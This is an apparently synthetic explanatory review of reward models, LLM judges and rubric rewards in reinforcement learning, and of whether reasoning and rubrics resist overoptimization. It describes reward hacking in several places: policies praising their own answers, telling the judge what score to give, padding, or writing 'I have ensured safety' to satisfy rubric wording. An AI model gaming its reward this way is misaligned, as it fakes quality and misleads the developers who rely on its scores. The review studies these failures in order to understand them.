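# Do reasoning judges and rubrics make reward models harder to exploit?

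## Reward models, LLM judges and overoptimization

A large language model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response to a prompt, a scorer rates the response, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score it receives is called the reward. Because training optimizes only the score, a policy sometimes raises its reward by exploiting errors or gaps in the scorer instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

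For some tasks, a short program can score responses by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running a piece of software against its tests. Short stories, advice to someone going through a divorce and replies to a patient with chest pain have no answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging such responses means weighing several criteria at once, rather than just marking them right or wrong. So developers use another model as the scorer. For years that model usually produced only a number. Newer scorers write out their reasoning or grade the response against a list of explicit criteria, and the question is whether that makes them harder to exploit.

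### Scalar reward models

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that annotators compare responses instead of writing example answers because comparing is much easier and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to imitate.

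Developers fit a scalar reward model to these choices. They take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that would have predicted the next word, and put a small layer in its place that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. The model writes no text. The usual training objective goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, in which the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

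loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator chose, y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, and r the model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be used as a probability. If the two responses score the same, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Over many thousands of pairs, training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

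Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding a constant to every score changes none of the model's predictions, so a reward of 3.1 means nothing without another response's reward to compare it with. The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another on 60 to 75% of pairs. The loss also does not distinguish good reasons for preferring a response from features that merely tend to accompany good responses, such as length or tidy formatting.

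### How an LLM judge produces a score

A generative reward model, or LLM judge, keeps its final layer, so it still produces text. The developer inserts the prompt and the response into written instructions that ask for a verdict. The verdict must then be converted into a number the training algorithm can use.

The simplest way is to ask for one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, have their judges give an integer from 0 to 9, which comes out as a single token, the unit of text that a language model emits at each step. Before emitting it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and this leaves a choice about what to count as the score. One can take the likeliest digit. Or one can take the expected score, the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities:

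s = Σ x · p(x)

where x runs over the possible scores and the probabilities p(x) add up to 1.

*TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking a judge's top score maps quite different states of the judge onto the same number. For example, a judge might put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one response, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 5 for another. Both responses get a 7 if only the most likely digit counts, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.2. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), using the most likely token produced more ties than any other method tested. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually works better.

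Token probabilities can also turn a yes-or-no verdict into a graded score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of the "yes" tokens by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens, so a judge that assigns 0.72 to yes and 0.18 to no gives a score of 0.8.

Other judges compare responses in pairs. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of this type from MT-Bench, a test for chat models. The judge sees two answers and gives a short explanation, followed by a letter that marks A as better, B as better, or a tie. This ranks the two answers but doesn't measure how good either one is. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs.

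The MT-Bench prompt has the judge write its explanation before the letter of its verdict. Much of the later evidence depends on the distinction between answer-only judges, which output a score or verdict immediately, and reasoning judges, which first write a chain of reasoning about the response. A reasoning judge's probabilities for its final verdict depend on that text as well as on the response. Some model families can work either way, so researchers can compare the two modes in models of the same family and size. After a chain of reasoning, the probabilities often concentrate on one digit, so the expected score is close to the most likely score.

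In practice, an answer-only judge with an expected score is similar to a scalar reward model. Both compute one number without generating any text first. The main difference is that the reward model computes it with a new layer fitted to preference pairs, while the judge uses the probabilities of score tokens in the model's ordinary vocabulary.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric splits the verdict into parts. It is a list of written criteria, often with weights, and an LLM judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. A judge that checks a single criterion like this, or that checks a response against a reference answer, is a verifier. Positive weights go to things the response should do and negative weights to things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions as follows, with negative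 weights counted by their absolute size:

reward = (weight of satisfied positive criteria + weight of avoided negative criteria) / total weight of all criteria

An invented rubric for the patient with chest pain might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, 2 for explaining what to do while waiting, and −4 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 14. A reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance, explains what to do while waiting, and recommends no drug scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14, or 0.79.

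*Rubrics as Rewards* offers a looser alternative to the weighted sum, in which the judge sees the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives one overall score. The paper also notes that the checkable rewards used in mathematics are a special case of the weighted sum, with one criterion of weight 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out another common formula. It subtracts the weight of any faults from the weight of the satisfied positive criteria, divides by the total positive weight, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Under this formula, the same reply earns 7/10. An empty reply satisfies no positive criteria but also commits no faults, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29, under the first formula and 0 under the second.

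Under either formula, though, meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. In the example, a reply that only tells the patient to call an ambulance scores 0.64 on the first formula, the same as a reply that leaves out the ambulance but covers the two smaller points. Whoever wrote the rubric may not think those replies are equally good.

### From scores to training: GRPO

Gunjal and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and the 2026 comparison of reasoning and answer-only judges all turn scores into training updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, 8 or 16 in these experiments, and the judge scores every one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage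 more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in limited steps. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a critic, an additional model that is typically as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, so it needs no critic, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 4, 5, 5 and 8. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce responses like the fourth. That is what the developer wanted if the fourth response was better, but the advantage is still +1.67 if the judge scored a confident tone as accuracy, and confident responses then become more common in the next round.

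When all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point about problems that every attempt solves or none does. Whole-digit scores often tie, which is one practical reason to prefer expected scores. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Scores of 7.00, 7.05, 7.05 and 7.20 produce exactly the same advantages as the 4, 5, 5 and 8 above. A difference of a fifth of a point, which may be no more than a quirk of the judge's wording preferences, pushes the policy as hard as a difference of four points.

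Because of the same arithmetic, the choice between the two rubric formulas matters less than it seemed from the empty reply. Unless the second formula cuts off a negative total, the two formulas' scores for any one prompt differ only by a constant shift and scale. GRPO removes both, so the advantages are identical.

### Overoptimization

The standard way to study reward hacking by a trained policy comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In that paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimize against an imperfect reward model before real quality suffers. Collecting enough human judgments to measure this would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained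 smaller scalar reward models, called proxies, on these labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score along the way, without training the policy on it.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while, levelled off, and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy score keeps rising but the gold score no longer does.

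Gao and colleagues also fitted curves to the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. They used PPO for reinforcement learning, and alongside it tested a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. For the simpler method the gold score followed

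gold score = d(α − βd)

with the starting policy at zero. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws drag it back. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gains are gone, and by the gold score the policy is no better than when it began. For reinforcement learning the drag term grows with the logarithm of d, so the formula becomes d(α − β log d), but there too the curve rises and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training labels helped. A larger policy did not make things worse: a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

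Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved, independent noise, some responses would get high proxy scores partly by luck, so selecting for those scores would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but would still raise it. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the policy's drift toward responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy might learn that longer is always better, and the policy would keep adding length well past the point where it helps. They considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, so they did not expect to see this, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies could do it.

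Coste and colleagues reproduced the pattern a year later with openly available models. The 2026 experiments on LLM judges use the same design, with a training judge supplying the proxy reward and a stronger model serving as the gold judge.

A gold judge is practical to run at every stage of training, so it can show when its score starts to fall. If it also supplied the training judge's labels, any gap between the two judges' scores comes from the training judge's failure to copy it. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence of reward hacking. A rising one is harder to interpret because the gold judge is itself a model and may share the training judge's weaknesses. If both overrate long answers, both scores rise together and no gap appears. Gao and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. Their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they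 thought it might not carry over to real training because reward models' scores correlate with one another.

Using a larger gold model partly addresses this problem. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is usually larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. Mahmoud and colleagues go further and use three judges from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, crediting a criterion only when all three do. When compared with human graders in medicine and science, each judge scores about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Human graders agree with one another roughly as well. Mahmoud and colleagues still describe the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Requiring all three judges to agree removes credit that one judge grants by mistake, but it does not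 remove mistakes that all three share, and finding those requires human graders.

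## Three views on whether reasoning and rubrics protect a reward

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model is harder to exploit when it gives a written verdict instead of only a score. Some think that reasoning and rubrics remove the shortcuts policies find in scalar reward models. Others expect policies to find new shortcuts in the text itself. A third group thinks the format matters little compared with the judge's size, its training, and whether it can still judge the policy's outputs as they change during training. Few authors hold only one of these views, and several papers contain arguments for more than one.

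### The case for protection

The argument for reasoning starts with a criticism of scalar reward models. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that training a model to predict a single number makes poor use of what the underlying language model learned in pretraining. A scalar model also has to produce that number immediately, so if a response contains an incorrect sum, the model can't redo the sum before scoring the response.

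*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from grade-school mathematics. Tim cancels a $60 cable package, then pays $10 for Netflix and takes Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the pair. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. A model that outputs only the probability of correctness gave this solution 0.999. The paper's judge, which writes a step-by-step check before answering yes or no, calculated that the pair costs $16 and gave the solution 0.0015, the probability of "Yes" averaged over 32 separately written checks. When the judge picked the best of several candidate solutions, the share of problems solved on a standard set of such questions rose from 73% to 93.4%.

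In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to general preferences. They had an 8-billion-parameter model compare pairs of responses in writing, then trained it to favour its own reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that didn't. The judge was about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry reward model on prompts like those in its training data, and 10 to 45% more accurate on unfamiliar data. Since Gao and colleagues blamed overoptimization mostly on the policy's drift into unfamiliar text, such a judge ought to take longer to exploit.

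One of their examples also concerns answer length. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins in a full sentence. The trained judge chose the short answer, citing the user's request for two. The same model without that training praised the other list as more comprehensive.

In 2025 three groups built judges that work out what to look for before they judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, made from a 27-billion-parameter model. It reads a prompt with one or more responses, writes principles for judging them, critiques the responses against those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The developers first fine-tuned it on sampled judgments that agreed with known preferences, excluding cases that were too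 easy. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of +1 when the best response got the top score and −1 otherwise. The judge writes different principles on each run, so they could run it up to 32 times and add up the scores, whereas a scalar model would give the same score each time.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers claim that it is less biased across domains than scalar models. They trained a scalar model on the same base, which outscored DeepSeek-GRM 66.7 to 59.8 on a benchmark of checkable tasks but trailed it 57.9 to 69.0 on another benchmark, RMB. Bias here means uneven accuracy across kinds of task, which is different from being easy to exploit.

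*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that compares two responses after first classifying the task. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before choosing the better response. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and then applies them. The model was trained first to imitate judgments written by stronger models, then with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

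Chen and colleagues claim that RM-R1 judges content instead of surface features, and illustrate this with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage preferred a tidy list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, marked the list down for including skin lesions and vision loss, which it judged atypical of the disease, and chose the other response. The objection to vision loss is questionable, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, but a doctor could notice this problem by reading the verdict, which would not be possible with only a score such as 0.3.

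In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce position bias, the tendency of a judge to change its verdict when the two responses swap places. They built training pairs with a known winner without using human labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model produced the losing response by altering the user's instruction and answering the altered version, which gave a plausible but worse response. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing responses were solutions with wrong answers. They then trained the judge with GRPO, rewarding it for picking the winner, and in one version only if it did so in both orders. In the 8-billion-parameter judge, this cut the share of verdicts that flipped on one benchmark from 36.8% to 28.7%. They also trained a judge that sees one response at a time, so order cannot affect its scores, and rewarded it when the better response of a pair got the higher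 score.

The argument for rubrics is that they make a vague judgment checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that splitting quality into criteria makes verification manageable in fields that lack a verifiable reward. For example, it is hard to check whether a response is good medical advice, but fairly easy to check whether it tells the patient to call an ambulance. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that people can read a rubric and control what it rewards. If a bad response scores well, a developer can find the criterion responsible and rewrite it, which nobody can do with the final layer of a scalar reward model.

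Gunjal and colleagues had a model such as GPT-4o write a rubric from the reference answer for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For a prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours, the essential criteria include the correct formula and a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Another criterion is an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded the policy's responses.

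Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' quirks, and that rubrics let small judges do work that would otherwise need large ones. Rubrics improved results for judges of every size they tested, and most for the smallest. The evidence is weaker for their claim that rubrics also make results more consistent across judge sizes. Scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.254 without rubrics and from 0.250 to 0.279 with them, so the spread shrank only from 0.034 to 0.029.

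### The case that the weak spot moves

Unlike a scalar reward model, an LLM judge takes instructions, and it reads them in the same stream of text as the response it grades. A policy can therefore write for the judge as well as for the user, by praising its own answer, claiming to have met every requirement, or telling the judge what score to give. Liu and colleagues, who compared reasoning and answer-only judges in 2026, added a rule against such responses to their judge's prompt because policies had begun to produce them in early runs. Some judges even accept a near-empty response such as "Thought process:" as correct. On this view, reasoning is not a sure defence, because a judge that starts from a false claim in the response can reason carefully to the wrong verdict.

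Rubrics have a different weakness. A response can satisfy the wording of a criterion but defeat its purpose, which Shan and Shao call linguistic reward hacking. A policy rewarded for completeness may pad its answers, one rewarded for safety may refuse reasonable requests, and one rewarded for taking precautions may just write "I have ensured safety". Shan and Shao trace these failures to criteria that are ambiguous or don't specify what counts as meeting them. They present this as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, attributes the problem both to rubrics that leave something out and to verifiers that misjudge a criterion. A reply could meet every item on the sodium bicarbonate rubric and still recommend a dangerous second drug, because no item mentions other drugs.

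Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the general argument into a formula. They write the judge's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the response, B is the judge's bias and ε is noise. Bias is the credit the judge gives for features that don't make a response better, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage at which the policy's average B rises while its average r stays flat or falls.

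Noise favours different responses each time, so over many updates it largely cancels out. Bias doesn't cancel out, because the same boast earns the same bonus every time. A simplified model shows where this leads. Suppose each training step makes responses more or less likely in proportion to how far their scores lie above or below the average. Up to a constant step size, the averages then change by

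change in average r = Var(r) + Cov(r, B)

change in average B = Var(B) + Cov(r, B)

The variance, Var, measures how much the policy's responses to a prompt differ in quality or in bias. The covariance, Cov, is negative when responses that receive more bias tend to be worse.

Early in training, the responses differ a lot in quality. If the variance of quality, Var(r), is 4, the variance of bias, Var(B), is 1, and their covariance is −0.5, quality rises by 3.5 and bias by 0.5. Later, the policy gives mostly competent answers, and Var(r) might fall to 0.25. Var(B) could still be 1, since only some answers contain boasting. With a covariance of −0.4, quality falls by 0.15 while bias rises by 0.6. The judge's score rises in both cases. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which speeds up the later stage.

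So the policy starts exploiting the bias B once it has used up the easy gains in quality. True quality then falls, rather than levelling off, only if the features that B rewards make answers worse, as padding does. Reasoning and rubrics change what B contains but don't eliminate it. A judge that no longer rewards length may still reward a confident self-assessment. A rubric's omissions also add to B, because answers get credit that a full assessment would have withheld.

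Defenders of rubrics can reply that developers can at least read the criteria and fix them. But someone has to know about a loophole before writing a criterion against it. Gunjal and colleagues found that including pitfall criteria made little difference to their trained policies. They suggested that models struggle to write good ones because they have to anticipate how a policy will fail.

### The case that format is secondary

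Mahan and colleagues' ocean-animals example can also support a different conclusion, because both judges reasoned before choosing but differed in their training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a larger difference of this kind. They measured how often four versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge, all of which wrote out their reasoning, agreed with their gold judge about which of two stories was better. Agreement was 60.0% without further training, 60.7% after training on the judge's own successful reasoning, 64.7% after training to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after training with GRPO.

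The choice of training objective matters too. Feng and colleagues criticise the reward rules behind RM-R1 and J1, which treat a preference as an answer that is either right or wrong. In their tests, judges trained this way were often unstable and frequently did worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry loss gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong. If a judge scores the preferred response 0.9 and the other 0.1, the pair's weight is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. If the scores are reversed, the weight is 0.9. Feng and colleagues restored this weighting for reasoning judges and report better results than with the simpler rules.

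Criteria don't automatically help either. When Liu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles before judging, its accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons went from 76.1 to 75.9. It rose to 77.8 when they kept only the principles that led to correct scores. They also fine-tuned a 236-billion-parameter model for judging, and it was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model known for long chains of reasoning.

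Raychev and colleagues, two of whom (Lile and Rafailov) also worked on *Generative Reward Models*, add that judging a fixed set of responses differs from rewarding a policy whose responses keep changing. A judge may rank human-written stories well and still misjudge the stories a policy writes after hundreds of updates. Its errors also matter more on some pairs of responses than on others, because some pairs change the policy more. Shan and Shao similarly argue that a rubric item such as "factual accuracy" is a different test for a model that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong, even with the same wording.

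If this is right, many comparisons between reasoning and answer-only judges are hard to interpret. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO and their answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that this compares two training recipes rather than isolating reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently in their 2026 experiments. Their reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, while the answer-only judges saw only the scores, and access to that reasoning turned out to be essential.

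### Where the views disagree

The three views differ most clearly in what they predict about training. If reasoning and rubrics protect a reward, policies trained on them should keep improving under a gold judge past the point where training on a scalar reward model would have made them worse. If reasoning and rubrics only move the weak spot, the gold score may also keep rising, but only because the gold judge shares the new weak spot. If format is secondary, which type of reward model works best should depend on the training recipe, the size of the judge and the policy.

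Other disagreements concern the judge's design. Longer reasoning should help if judges fail because they check too little, but it may do nothing for a judge that was never trained in what to check. Having the judge compare two responses or consult a reference answer might expose a bad response, or it might give the policy something new to imitate. It also matters whether simple exploits, such as near-empty responses, still work on judges that reason, and whether new criteria can close a rubric's gaps faster than a policy finds them. A model that judges its own outputs has to protect the reward with the same knowledge it used to produce the response.

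The case for protection also relies heavily on evidence from outside policy training. Most of the judges described above are known for their scores on benchmarks of fixed responses, so the case depends on whether those scores predict which judges stay reliable when a policy is optimized against them. Reading a judge's written reasons helps people repair it only if those reasons actually determine its scores. Reasoning also has to justify the compute it uses. J1's pairwise judges write about 500 tokens per verdict, and a developer could instead use that compute to run a larger answer-only judge.

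## Scalar reward models against rubric and generative judges

The most direct test would train two identical policies, one on a scalar reward model and the other on a judge that writes text or applies criteria, then compare them under a gold judge. Many papers on reasoning judges report a "non-reasoning" baseline, but it is usually an answer-only judge, not a scalar reward model. The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues use such baselines, so they can show whether reasoning helps, but not how either judge compares with a scalar reward model. Only a handful of papers from 2025 and 2026 make that comparison, and each changes something else at the same time.

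### Errors at the top of the scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) begin *Chasing the Tail* by asking which scoring errors do the most damage. Reinforcement learning for language models usually balances a higher reward against a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for moving away from the starting policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

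Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the starting policy's responses, and β is 0.1. A response with a reward of 1 is upweighted by a factof about 22,000, while one with a reward of 0.5 is upweighted by a factor of 148. After training, the top-scoring tenth makes up 63% of what the policy writes, and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. Reward errors therefore affect the trained policy mainly when they occur among high-scoring responses, because it hardly ever writes low-scoring ones.

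Zhang and colleagues derive the policy's win rate against its own starting point:

win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here q(u) is the true quality of the responses with proxy reward u, expressed as a rank from 0 to 1. The table applies this formula to three scorers. The first ranks all responses correctly. The second reverses the order within the better half, so a middling response gets the top score. The third reverses the order within the worse half.

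| Penalty β | Correct scorer | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 52% | 98% |

As the penalty shrinks and the policy moves further from its starting point, the second scorer's win rate rises and then falls, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The third scorer does almost as well as the correct one.

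Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from failing to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The formula supports the slightly broader claim that overoptimization depends on the true quality of whatever gets the highest proxy rewards, so a scorer that gives top marks to nonsense does even more harm. Misranking only the very best responses does limited harm. For example, reversing the order of the top tenth lowers the win rate that training can eventually reach from 100% to 90%. The derivation assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy reward, which isn't true of a scorer that overrates length.

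A reward model needs examples of the best responses to rank them correctly, but the starting policy rarely produces any. Developers can take examples from stronger models. However, a scalar reward model trained on these examples learns whatever predicts the preferred response, including stylistic habits unrelated to quality. A rubric can filter out these habits. To write one, a language model compares two strong responses and records the difference that matters as a criterion. The verifier then checks only the criteria, so a stronger model's phrasing or layout doesn't affect the reward unless a criterion mentions it.

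In one of their examples, a girl has pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a channel for venous blood behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. GPT-4.1, which wrote the rubrics, then compared the responses. Only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion for that, along with others such as naming further nerves at risk. On the new rubric, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The procedure can run for several rounds, each comparing the two highest-scoring responses on the current rubric.

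This filter depends on the model that writes the rubric. If GPT-4.1 writes a criterion that rewards a stronger model's habit rather than a real improvement, the policy will learn the habit anyway. The most common type of revision to the health rubrics, about a sixth of the total, required responses to state or justify something explicitly. A policy may be able to satisfy such a criterion by adding a sentence.

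### Rubrics and checklists in training

Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions, using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubric criteria, while the scalar reward models, also with 8 billion parameters, were trained on pairs that GPT-4.1 had labelled. GPT-4.1 was also the gold judge and compared each trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the starting policy. The second measure was HealthBench, a medical test that grades responses against criteria from experts.

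| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Scalar model, trained on a stronger model's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Scalar model, trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined on one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined on four varied strong pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

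Rubrics written from the prompt alone produced a worse policy than the scalar model trained on the policy's own responses. Rubrics refined on four varied pairs beat every scalar model on both win rate and HealthBench score, while rubrics refined on a single pair beat them only on HealthBench. Adding a stronger model's responses to the scalar model's training data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scalar model had learned superficial features that an LLM judge rewards.

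The scalar models may have been at a disadvantage, however. Their outside examples came from one stronger model, while the best rubrics drew on responses from sixteen models. The scalar models also made ten passes through their training data. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, trains its Bradley-Terry model for a single pass because such models are known to overfit after that. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have successfully trained scalar models on other models' responses, using up to 20 million examples.

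Longer training runs tested for overoptimization, but only with rubrics. Policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined much later. The refined rubrics also agreed more often with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong responses was better, 47.9% of the time instead of 40.3%, counting ties as errors. On weaker responses the gain was smaller, from 66.2% to 69.8%. This fits the theory about the top of the scale. The longer runs show that better rubrics delay the decline, but not when a policy trained on a scalar reward model would have declined.

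Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used everyday requests to chatbots in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72-billion-parameter model read several responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then scored two responses from the policy from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Where a short program could check a requirement exactly, such as the number of times a letter appears, they also included its result.

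They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without generating new responses during training. For the baselines, two published scalar reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), chose the better response instead. In another baseline, the 72-billion-parameter model scored responses without a checklist.

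| Who chose the better response | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.9 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 78.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 78.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 77.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

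The IFEval scores count individual instructions under strict checking, the FollowBench scores require a response to meet every constraint, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. Only the checklist improved all five scores. But the first three benchmarks test whether a response obeys explicit constraints, which is what a checklist spells out. Skywork did better on the other two, which measure general quality. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

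The comparison with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist is more informative than the comparison with the scalar models, because the scalar models were much smaller than the judge. Without a checklist, the judge made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. The programs don't explain the difference, since the checklist still raised the FollowBench score to 73.8 without them.

DPO also limits what these results can show about reward hacking. The policy learned from pairs sampled before training, so it had little chance to find new responses that a scorer overrates. Even so, in early experiments the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by requiring in every checklist that the response address the request directly.

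### Turning a written preference into a reward

A generative judge that compares two responses outputs a letter, but GRPO needs a number for every response. The usual solution is to compare each response with a reference response from the current policy and use the probability the judge assigns to that response's letter as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this discards much of the information in the judge's assessment. After the judge has reasoned in writing, the probability tends to collapse towards 0 or 1, so a slightly better response and a far better one get nearly the same reward. Intermediate probabilities are not much more useful, because they reflect the judge's confidence rather than the size of the difference in quality.

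Ranking-based Reward Construction scores a response by how many comparisons it wins. The judge compares the policy's responses either with one another or with a fixed set of "anchor" responses that a reference policy wrote. With eight anchors and 0.1 points per win, a response that beats seven anchors gets 0.7. To reduce noise, the judge can repeat each comparison eight times and go with the majority.

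The comparison with scalar reward models is unusually well matched because both kinds of reward model started from the same Llama model and trained for one pass on the same 40,500 preference examples. The table gives the results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
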